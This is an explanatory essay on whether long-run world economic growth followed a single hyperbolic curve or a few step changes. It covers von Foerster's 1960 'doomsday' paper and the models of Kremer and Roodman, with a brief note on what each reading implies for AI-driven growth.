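# Long-run world economic growth: one hyperbolic curve or a few step changes, and what each implies for AI

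## The two readings and the arithmetic behind them

World economic output has grown for about 12,000 years, and its growth has sped up. Gross world product, or GWP, is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) gives GWP from the year 1 to 2025, also adjusted for differences in living costs between countries. Figures for earlier dates rest on rough population estimates and the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), a paper from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, puts output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 prices (4 million people at $400 a head), and at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output doubled about fifteen and a half times between those dates, with the first doubling taking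 some 6,000 years and the last taking nineteen.

Growth rates calculated from the same series rise from each period to the next. They average about 0.04% a year up to AD 1000, 0.17% from 1000 to 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820, 1.4% from 1820 to 1913, and 3.9% from 1950 to 2019.

There are two competing descriptions of this record. In the first, a single self-reinforcing process drove the whole acceleration. The world economy grew faster because it was larger, and the Industrial Revolution was a later part of the same curve. In the second, growth was slow and roughly steady within each era and jumped at a few transitions, above all the industrial one. The growth rates of 0.5% in the eighteenth century and 1.4% in the nineteenth are two more points on the rising curve under the first description, but part of a single unfinished transition under the second. Proponents of both accept that growth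 accelerated, but they disagree about how it went from slow to fast, and disagree much more about what comes next.

### Constant growth and growth that feeds on itself

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. If the rate stays constant, the growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 divided by the rate. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year and in about 1,700 years at 0.04%. Both are exponential growth, although in everyday speech "exponential" means fast.

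Hyperbolic growth is a different thing. Here the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger, so doublings get shorter and shorter. The standard way to write it, with y for output and t for time, is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a constant that sets the overall pace and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. When B is 0, size drops out and the growth is exponential. When B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Any B above 0 counts as hyperbolic.

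The odd behaviour of this equation comes out most easily from following y^(−B) instead of y. As output rises, y^(−B) falls, and a line of calculus shows that it falls at the constant rate sB. A quantity that falls in a straight line must hit zero on some particular date, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Written out in full, with y₀ for output today, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

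and the bracket reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(sB). Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. Since today's growth rate is s·y₀^B, the expression simplifies to something anyone can work out on paper:

years left until the singularity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If growth is now 3% a year and B is 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output, the singularity is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, away. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and so multiplies the time left by 0.68. The first doubling takes 19 years, and the next four take 13, 9, 6 and 4. After ten doublings, output is about a thousand times its present level and growing at 136% a year, and the singularity is 16 months away.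 An economy that kept growing at 3% would be about six times its present size after the same 61 years.

The answer depends heavily on B. With B = 1, the wait is 33 years. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the likely effects of AI, has the fitted curve diverging about 200 years after growth reaches 1% a year, which is what the rule gives for B = 0.5. The rule also assumes that today's growth rate lies on the curve. If growth has fallen below it, either the divergence will come later or the curve no longer applies, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

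No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so nobody treats the singularity as a literal forecast. It is useful as a sign that growth must stop following the equation sometime before the predicted date.

In a step-change series, output might grow at 0.1% a year for 1,605 years, then at 3% a year for the 153 years up to the present. A hyperbolic curve with B = 0.55 that starts at the same output and growth rate also reaches the same final output and growth rate after 1,758 years. The table shows both, with starting output set to 1.

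| Years from the present | Hyperbolic: output | Hyperbolic: growth rate | One jump: output | One jump: growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,758 | 1 | 0.10% | 1 | 0.10% |
| −1,000 | 2.7 | 0.17% | 2.1 | 0.10% |
| −500 | 8.5 | 0.32% | 3.5 | 0.10% |
| −153 | 49 | 0.85% | 5 | 0.10%, then 3% |
| 0 | 485 | 3% | 485 | 3% |
| +50 | 11,500 | 17% | 2,200 | 3% |

The two series match at the start and end but differ in between, and just before the jump one economy is ten times the size of the other. The real-world evidence that could separate the two readings therefore comes from the centuries before about 1800, for which the data are poor. A step-change history can also have any number of steps, and one with enough small steps looks much like a curve, so the second reading is distinct from the first only if the transitions are few.

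### The doomsday paper of 1960

The best-known use of the hyperbolic equation modelled population rather than economic output, and the date it predicted has just passed. In November 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a short article, *Doomsday*, in *Science* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Biologists usually assume that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply and then level off. But humans can communicate and form coalitions. The three argued that this can continue until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature, and that a bigger coalition may well play better. So they tried assuming that the growth rate rises with the population.

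They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve by least squares. The scale exponent B was almost exactly 1 (they wrote it as 1/k, with k = 0.990), and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. With B so close to 1, each doubling takes half of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. (The paper prints 0.445 for this fraction, but its formula gives 0.50.) The fitted curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years.

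The fit was stable. Charlemagne could have placed the date to within 300 years by the same method, using the population evidence available in his reign, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. When extended backwards, the curve gave a believable 200,000 people a million years ago, but it put the first human being some 200 billion years in the past, many times any estimate of the age of the universe. Von Foerster and colleagues explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back. The result also suggests that a curve can fit two thousand years closely and still give nonsense when extended far enough in either direction.

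The date 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and the 13th, a Friday, was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, pointing to the error margin in the small print. The press of the time left out the margin, as in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), which appeared two weeks after the article.

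It is harder to say how seriously the three meant the rest. They mock the pessimists who expected famine, because technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, and write that our descendants will not starve but "will be squeezed to death." Then they turn practical and call for a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which in 1960 would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue in cheek throughout and meant to show the futility of projecting a fixed model onto a system that can regulate itself. Rocha was replying to Javier Birchenall's retrospective in *Science*, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" (2026), and faulted it for missing the humour. The original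 article supports Rocha at least in part, since its subtitle makes the whole prediction conditional on population growing as it had for the last two millennia, and its final pages discuss how to prevent such growth.

It did not. World population was about 8.30 billion in July 2026 and growing by 0.83% a year, according to the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The growth rate had peaked within a few years of the article. Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026) puts the peak in 1963, at just over 2%, while the figures in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, put it in 1968, at 2.1%. Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was then, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13,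 2026* (2026), so the cut proposed in the article has more or less happened. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that demographers in dozens of countries are worried about too few births instead.

Accounts of when the formula failed differ by more than a decade. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk also writes that it held until the 1990s. In a conference talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms reports that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. But according to TechSpot's news report on the anniversary, *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), the close fit ended in the late 1970s, and the link between population size and growth first weakened in the mid-1960s. The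 table below compares the 1960 formula with the population series in Roodman's technical paper, which explains most of the disagreement.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate by the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
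| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9% | 1.2% |

In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted and rose to about a tenth above it. Growth then fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, but total population stayed above the formula's figure until about 1993. Judged by totals alone, the model would have seemed sound for about twenty years after its mechanism had stopped working. Even in 2000, the total was off by only 13%, while the growth rate was off by a factor of nearly three. Totals respond slowly to changes in growth, which is a reason to judge any hyperbolic model by growth rates.

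The forecast failed because the population growth rate had been falling for six decades, even as the population more than doubled. The passing of 13 November 2026 alone proved little, since the stated margin extends into 2032. The falling growth rate is strong evidence against a hyperbolic law for population in the modern era. It is weaker evidence against one for output, because output per person rose as families shrank and, as Roodman points out, growth in total economic activity has slowed less than population growth. The debate is therefore now mostly about GWP.

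The choice between the two readings matters for AI because Roodman thinks machines that can do research and other skilled work are the most plausible cause of another great rise in output. If one feedback loop produced all past growth, such machines would strengthen that loop, and we might expect growth to climb through 5% and 10% before going higher. If past growth came in a few step changes, we would expect growth to stay steady at 3% until just before the next jump, so steady growth would not show that a jump is far off.

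## The single-curve case: more people, more ideas, faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that people cooperate better in larger numbers, but did not say what the cooperation produces. Economists say it produces ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, who have still more ideas. This feedback loop could be the single process behind the whole acceleration.

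Economists proposed the parts of the loop before anyone combined them. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the food supply limits population. In 1960 Simon Kuznets pointed out that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries benefit everybody, and Julian Simon later built on this. Ester Boserup proposed another reason for the same link in 1965, that crowding forces farmers to adopt more productive methods. Ronald Lee put Malthus and Boserup into a single model in 1988, and Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, rebuilt it into the version most people now cite.

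Kremer preferred Kuznets's reason to Boserup's. If need drives invention, as Boserup argued, people should have invented less as they got richer, yet over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. Kremer's equations also differ from Lee's. In Lee's, as Roodman notes, population can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, whereas Kremer's lead to the hyperbolic equation and its singularity. The feedback loop therefore doesn't by itself imply a singularity.

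### Why ideas give increasing returns

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. A field, for example, can feed only so many people. A method of ploughing is non-rival, because any number of farmers can use it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this difference. Jones (2019) reviews that work in *Paul Romer* and illustrates the difference with oral rehydration therapy, a few minerals and a little sugar dissolved in water in the right proportions, which keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each child needs another dose, but the recipe had to be discovered only once.

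Non-rivalry leads to increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling every input more than doubles output. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, which it makes in one factory with 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers can use the same design, so adding it doubles the amount of storage produced. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive as a result, the two factories would produce three times the original amount. In symbols, with A for ideas and X for all the rival inputs, F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

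One more computer makes one worker more productive, but a spreadsheet program, once written, can help any number of workers. Jones stresses that income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. Population size can matter for growth because more people can produce more ideas.

In Romer's 1990 model, growth depends on human capital, meaning people's education and training, so a large population is not enough. Population is a reasonable proxy for human capital only while the average person's training stays about the same. If human capital is too low, growth may not start, a case Romer thought might be relevant to history. Such a threshold would fit the step-change view better than the single curve.

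### From ideas to hyperbolic growth

Kremer begins with production. World output Y depends on technology A and population P, with the amount of land fixed:

Y = A·P^α

Here α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer takes α to be about two-thirds. With technology unchanged, doubling the population then raises output by only 59%, and income per person falls by a fifth.

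Next comes the Malthusian condition. When income per person is above subsistence, the population grows until crowding brings income down again, and when income is below subsistence the population shrinks. Kremer's simple version makes this adjustment instant, so that income per person always equals some subsistence level m. Since income per person is A·P^(α−1), this gives

A = m·P^(1−α)

Technology thus determines how many people the land can support. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so with α = 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this part of the theory by comparing pre-industrial countries, and found that better technology led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

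The remaining equation describes how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt = g·P^ψ·A^φ

The constant g is research productivity. The exponent ψ (psi) measures how the flow of ideas changes with population. It is 1 if twice as many people have twice as many ideas, lower if they duplicate each other's work, and higher if they stimulate each other, as Kuznets thought they do in cities. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further invention. If φ is 1, each new idea raises technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0, each adds the same absolute amount, and if φ is negative, past discoveries make the next ones harder to find.

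Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g·P^ψ·A^(φ−1). Multiplying that by 1/(1−α) gives the growth rate of population. Replacing A with m·P^(1−α) then leaves population as the only variable:

population growth rate = constant × P^B, where B = ψ − (1−φ)(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation. Output is simply m times population, so it grows at the same rate, with the same B.

In the formula for B, ψ is the boost from having more inventors. The second term, (1−φ)(1−α), slows growth because a larger population needs better technology to feed it, and when φ is below 1, better technology is harder to improve by a given percentage. If ψ and φ are both 1, the second term is zero and B is 1, as von Foerster and colleagues found. If ψ stays at 1 but φ is 0 and α is 2/3, B is 2/3, and doubling the population raises the growth rate by 59%. B falls to zero when the second term equals ψ. With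 ψ = 1 and α = 2/3, this happens at φ = −2, where growth is exponential. For any lower φ, growth slows as the population rises.

Some modern evidence puts φ close to that point. Bloom and colleagues found that American research became much less productive between 1930 and 2015. Roodman converts this finding into a φ of about −2.1, which makes B −0.03 in the formula above. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, likewise warns that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if we estimate a key parameter from recent data. But B also depends on how much land matters. When Kremer adds capital such as tools and buildings, which can grow along with output, land's share of output replaces 1−α. If that share is a tenth, a φ of −2.1 gives a B of 0.69. The estimate of φ also comes from modern research, so it may not apply well to ancient farmers.

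### The test on world population

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, using world population figures from historical compilations and the United Nations. If B is 1, growth rates plotted against population should form a straight line through the origin. If technology advanced independently of population, the line would be flat. The fitted line rises by 0.524 percentage points of annual growth for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and passes almost exactly through the origin. It accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

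The table compares this line with the growth rates in Kremer's data. Each rate is the average up to the next date in the series.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth rate on the fitted line | Growth rate in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.001% | 0.069% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 | 0.19% | −0.03% |
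| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

From 1000 to 1960 the line fits well, apart from disasters such as the Black Death. In 1000 BCE it is too low by a factor of six, and in 4000 BCE by a factor of about fifty. These misses hardly affect the overall fit, because the regression measures errors in percentage points and the predicted and actual rates are both tiny. The 92% therefore mostly reflects the fit over the last two centuries. Kremer also ran a version that gives longer periods, and therefore the distant past, more weight. The slope stays about the same, at 0.504, but the share of variation explained drops to 62%.

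The positive slope itself is robust. It is 0.537 if the data start in 200 BCE, and between 0.50 and 0.82 in three other sets of population estimates. Random errors in the population estimates would also tend to hide the relationship, since an estimate that is too low at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast.

When Kremer estimated B from the data, the results ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980. Roodman objects that this method adds a separate random error to each period, whereas in a feedback loop the effects of a shock persist. A plague, for example, leaves fewer people to have ideas, and so slows growth for a long time afterwards.

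One of Kremer's results favours the step-change reading. When the data end in 1960, before population growth levelled off, a standard statistical test can detect a structural break in 1800, a change in the relationship between population and growth. With the later years included, the test finds no break. Kremer thought that research productivity might have risen around 1800, or that a group of related inventions had arrived together. A sudden jump in growth could also produce a rising line. Garfinkel points out that if a population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by 2% a year, the same kind of regression would find a slope, B, clearly above zero.

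Kremer's reply to such alternatives partly appeals to simplicity. Before anyone looked at the long-run data, economists already expected larger populations to produce more technology, and a very simple model then fitted those data surprisingly well. Models with a sharp break treat nearly everything before the break as stagnation, even though the wheel, the plough and the compass were invented in that period.

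But the fit does not show that people's ideas caused growth to speed up. B is also 1 when ψ = 0 and φ = 4, in which case technological progress depends on existing technology and not on the number of people. Kremer rejects this version because it implies that technology, which roughly doubled after the Second World War, should then have advanced eight times as fast, and it did not. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, get the same curve from a model without land or technology, in which population rises in proportion to the number of possible pairs of people.

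To find separate values for ψ and φ, Kremer used the modern economy, where population no longer follows output. If population grows at a steady rate n, the equation for ideas implies that technology also grows steadily, at ψn/(1−φ). Kremer took growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population, required B to be 1 in the past, and got φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. The same rule for producing ideas therefore gives hyperbolic growth when extra output leads to more people, and exponential growth when it does not. In Kremer's fuller model, incomes slowly rise to the point where birth rates fall, so the levelling off after 1960 does not contradict the theory.

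### Regions cut off by the rising sea

The other test compares places instead of dates. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, the rising sea flooded land bridges and left the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island with almost no contact with one another. If they all started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology by 1500, when contact was resuming. The test needs isolated regions because ideas otherwise spread between them. In Kremer's example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can use inventions from all over the world.

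| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | – |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Old World was ahead, then the Americas, with their farms, cities and calendars, and then Australia, with its hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Kremer relied for this on *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* (Diamond 1993), an article about the island's isolation. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them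 off.

Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so if size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in exactly this order. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120. Four regions can't give a lower chance than 1 in 24, but even one swap between regions next to each other in the ranking would have raised the chance of matching at least that well to 1 in 6.

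A more serious problem is that large regions differ from small ones in more than population. Diamond explained Eurasia's lead by its size and its common climate, which made it easy for crops, animals and techniques to spread. This spread would produce the same ranking, and five cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

*Population and Technology* (Birchenall 2007), a preliminary draft, tries a fairer comparison, between the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa. Both run north to south across the equator and had few plants and animals suitable for farming, and the Sahara partly isolated Africa. Africa's farming population was larger and grew faster, yet the Americas had more cities, and Teotihuacan in Mexico was among the ten largest in the world in AD 400. This counts against Kremer, although cities are only one measure of technology, and Africans smelted iron, which nobody in the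 Americas did.

The predicted densities in the last column are a harder test than the ranking, and the results are mixed. The prediction is about right for Australia and Tasmania but too low for the Americas by a factor of six. To match the Old World, Kremer had to assume that population affects growth about six times as strongly as in the world regression. The Old World's population would then have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have reached infinity in the 1570s. In Kremer's data, world population was growing by 0.25% a year in 1500. Kremer admits to "heroic assumptions" and suggests that the estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low.

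The regional test is therefore modest evidence that larger connected populations develop technology faster, and that very small ones can lose it. It provides little evidence about the shape of growth over time, because sudden transitions might also come sooner in larger regions.

### What counts as technology

In Kremer's model, population could grow before the industrial era only because technology improved. Garfinkel doubts that innovation was so important. According to histories of China, much of the growth there between about AD 200 and 1800 came from new crops, first an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later maize and potatoes from the Americas. Farmers also drained marshes for rice paddies and terraced hillsides, and resources were better used as markets widened and property rights changed. New machines and better farming methods seem to have contributed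 less.

Roodman replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's post that economists use "technology" for anything that affects how much a society gets from given inputs, including institutions and culture. These could also improve faster with more people, since there may be more societies to try different arrangements and copy the successful ones. Inventions such as the printing press can speed this up. Garfinkel was not persuaded, and answered that institutions and culture seem to depend more on deeper structural forces than on a growing stock of ideas.

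Defining A broadly, as everything apart from people and land that affects output, makes the production equation true almost automatically. But it doesn't establish the acceleration, which comes from the equation for ideas. That equation requires A to be non-rival and to grow faster when there are more people. A new variety of rice meets both conditions fairly well, since any farmer can grow it from a neighbour's seed, and more farmers will notice more useful plants. American crops meet the second condition less clearly, because they reached China after a single unusual event, the crossing of the Atlantic. Cleared land doesn't fit, because it is as rival as any other land and the model holds the amount of land fixed. Trade allows people to specialise more in a larger market, so a larger population could speed up growth even without new ideas, and the single curve might then hold for a different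 reason.

Garfinkel also offers a thought experiment, but admits that it stretches the theory unfairly. If the world of 10,000 BCE had contained as many people as the world of 2020, and past discoveries make new ones even slightly harder, Kremer's equations imply that those hunter-gatherers would soon have been innovating faster than we do. Hardly anyone would believe that, and the natural explanation is that research productivity, g, was far lower among hunter-gatherers. Kremer accepts that g varies with institutions and income, but in the model these differences are fluctuations that average out over very long periods. If g instead rose permanently when people took up farming, writing or science, growth would have jumped each time, even if the feedback loop is real.

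## The single-curve case: Roodman's random-shock model of world output

Roodman fitted the hyperbolic curve to world output instead of population, and built the shocks that Kremer had treated as separate errors into the growth process itself. Such a model gives a range of possible histories and the probability of each. It could also have shown that an economy on a hyperbolic path may never reach the singularity. Roodman wrote the paper in June 2020 and posted it on arXiv in May 2026. Its data end in 2019.

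### Shocks that carry forward

The usual way to fit a growth curve is to calculate the growth the curve gives for each period and treat any difference from the recorded growth as an error. Kremer did this for periods of very different lengths, nearly all multiples of five years.

If an economy grows more slowly when it is smaller, an early shock reduces its final output more than a later shock of the same size. Suppose that an economy's growth over each five-year period, in percent, is a tenth of its output at the start of the period. Starting from 100, output grows by 10% to 110, and then by 11% to 122.1. Now suppose that a bad harvest takes ten percentage points off growth in one of the two periods. If the harvest fails in the second period, output ends at 111.1. If it fails in the first, output is still 100 after five years, grows by only 10% in the next five, and ends at 110.

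Someone with one observation every ten years would use the same formula with a single error for the whole decade. But two five-year steps with independent errors do not add up to such a ten-year step, because the first error changes growth in the second step. The method therefore assumes a different, incompatible process for each period length. It also tends to understate how far apart histories can drift. Good luck makes an economy larger, and a larger economy grows faster, so a few histories run far ahead of the rest.

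Roodman makes the time steps infinitely short, so that shocks arrive at every instant and growth over a thousand years is exactly the compounded growth of all the instants. Mathematicians call this a diffusion. Kiyosi Itô developed most of the calculus for it in the mid-twentieth century, and financial economists use it to price options.

### The equation

With Y for gross world product, the model in plain form is

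growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + noise

The first term is the hyperbolic equation again. The constant s reflects how much of their output people reinvest in the sources of growth and how much that investment yields, and B is the scale exponent. The constant δ (delta) is a gain or loss that does not depend on the size of the economy. It is negative if tools wear out and people forget skills faster than anything replaces them. A fourth parameter, σ (sigma), sets the size of the shocks. In full, the equation is

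dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

where dW is a random step, as likely to be up as down, with a variance equal to the time it covers.

Roodman chose the odd-looking square root because it makes the equation solvable. Let X stand for Y^(−B), which reaches zero when output becomes infinite. With shocks and depreciation, X follows

dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX)·dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the four original parameters. William Feller solved this equation in 1951. Economists call it the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process, after three of them who applied it to finance in 1985. The solution gives the probability of every possible level of output at any later date, given the level now. Roodman could therefore look for the parameters that make the recorded history most probable, however unevenly spaced the records are.

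To check the method, Roodman simulated many histories with B set to 0.552 and estimated B from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. The test was bound to favour the new method because the simulated data came from Roodman's own equation, but it shows how much less precise Kremer's method is if that equation is right.

A drawback of the solvable form is that shocks to the growth rate have to get larger as output rises, because B also appears in the noise term. With Roodman's preferred estimates, the standard deviation of yearly growth is about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and ten points in 2019. World output would now shrink in about one year out of four, but in Roodman's data it shrank only once between 1950 and 2019, by 0.7% in 2009. Roodman accepts that the fixed form may overstate or understate how random economic history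 has been.

### Four fits to world output

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series, which start in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE and use either every yearly figure after 1950 or one per decade. Roodman prefers the later start because language developed only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and before then a new technique may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors. He prefers one figure per decade because yearly output may tend to return to its trend after a boom or slump. The model does not allow for this tendency, which would make B look too low.

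| Data used | B (standard error) | Median year of explosion, starting from 2019 (standard error) | Chance of never exploding, starting from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
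| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | about 1 in 6 billion |

"Explosion" here means that output becomes infinite. B is far above zero in all four fits, and a statistical test on each firmly rejects exponential growth at a single constant rate. This does not count against the step-change reading, in which the rate is constant only within each era.

The last column varies so much because of depreciation. When output is very small, δ outweighs s·Y^B and the economy tends to shrink. In the first fit, the two balance at an output of $77 million a year, and the series starts below that, with an output of $50 million and a population of 125,000. Roodman simulated 99 histories from that starting point, and only one took off. In the preferred fit, the two balance at about $69 million, though with a very wide margin of error, and output in 10,000 BCE was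 already $1.6 billion.

Roodman suggests two explanations for the 98%. Humanity may have been very lucky, and only a lucky species would be around to fit the curve. Or a model with one variable and fixed parameters may be wrong for a period that long. The second seems more likely, since the same parameters would have to hold before and after language developed.

In Roodman's preferred fit, world output has about a 10^−69 chance of never exploding from its 2019 level. It would avoid exploding only if the economy shrank to around a millionth of its present size, where depreciation dominates. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, but they made almost no difference. The 10^−69 figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. Any reasonable doubt about that is far larger than 10^−69, so the figure is not a usable estimate of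 the real probability.

Errors in the ancient figures matter less than one might expect. Roodman divided output in 10,000 BCE by 2.7 and later figures by smaller factors, approaching 1 for recent years. This lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median explosion to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors gave 0.62 and 2043. But each run shifts all the figures in the same direction, so neither tests the effect of a wrongly shaped path between two ancient dates. Roodman also tried an older output series by the economist Brad DeLong. With both series ending in 2000, the switch lowered B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the median explosion from 2031 to 2022.

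### Alternative histories

Once the parameters are fixed, a computer can rerun the model from 10,000 BCE with new random shocks. Roodman plotted twenty such histories in the companion article. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one of them, and in some it has still not exploded by AD 5000. Roodman imagines that in a history with an early explosion, somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other inventions built on it.

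The median date, starting from 10,000 BCE, is 1527. The solution to the equation also gives the spread: with the parameters at their best estimates, about 90% of histories explode between 1900 BCE and AD 7400. In this model, then, a take-off was almost certain, but its date was a matter of luck across some nine thousand years. Nothing about the eighteenth century had to be special. By 2019 most of that luck is in the past, and 90% of the histories that start there explode between about 2039 and 2059. (The margin of ±16 years in the companion article is a different quantity, the uncertainty in estimating the median.)

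Roodman also simulated 10,000 histories, varying the parameters slightly in each to account for errors in the estimates. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these, although it rose faster than the model allows for in the nineteenth century and more slowly after 1960. This closeness to the middle is partly to be expected, because Roodman fitted the parameters to this same history and the simulated range is very wide.

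### Population and income per person

Applying the same method to world population, Roodman estimated B at 0.56, with a standard error of 0.07, which is about half of Kremer's estimate. The median explosion year moves to 2175, give or take 48 years, presumably because birth rates have fallen.

The model fits income per person much less well. B is 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which Roodman used to represent the richest economies because its records are long and it was fairly rich in both Roman and modern times. With these parameters, more than half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE reach infinite income before 6600 BCE. No single set of parameters fits both the many thousands of years of almost constant income and the steep climb that followed.

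Roodman had warned that the model was not suited to income per person. People reinvest output, not output per person, and modeling the Malthusian condition takes at least two variables, population and technology, that affect each other. Still, the failure limits the single-curve case. One smooth equation can describe the total size of the economy fairly well, but the rise in living standards looks much more like a step, and explaining why requires a fuller theory such as Kremer's.

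### Why self-feeding growth is unstable

Roodman argues that his one-variable curve is more than curve-fitting because it approximates ordinary growth theory, provided that every input to production depends on past output.

Suppose an economy has one unit each of technology, labour, capital and skills, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Twice as many trained workers with twice as many tools produce twice as much, and the better technology doubles this again, so output rises to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

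The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman shows that when all inputs depend on output, steady growth is practically impossible, and the economy either shrinks away or explodes. In one simulation, an economy that started with 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills stagnated for many centuries and then exploded around 1800. Another that started with 0.03107 units of each never took off.

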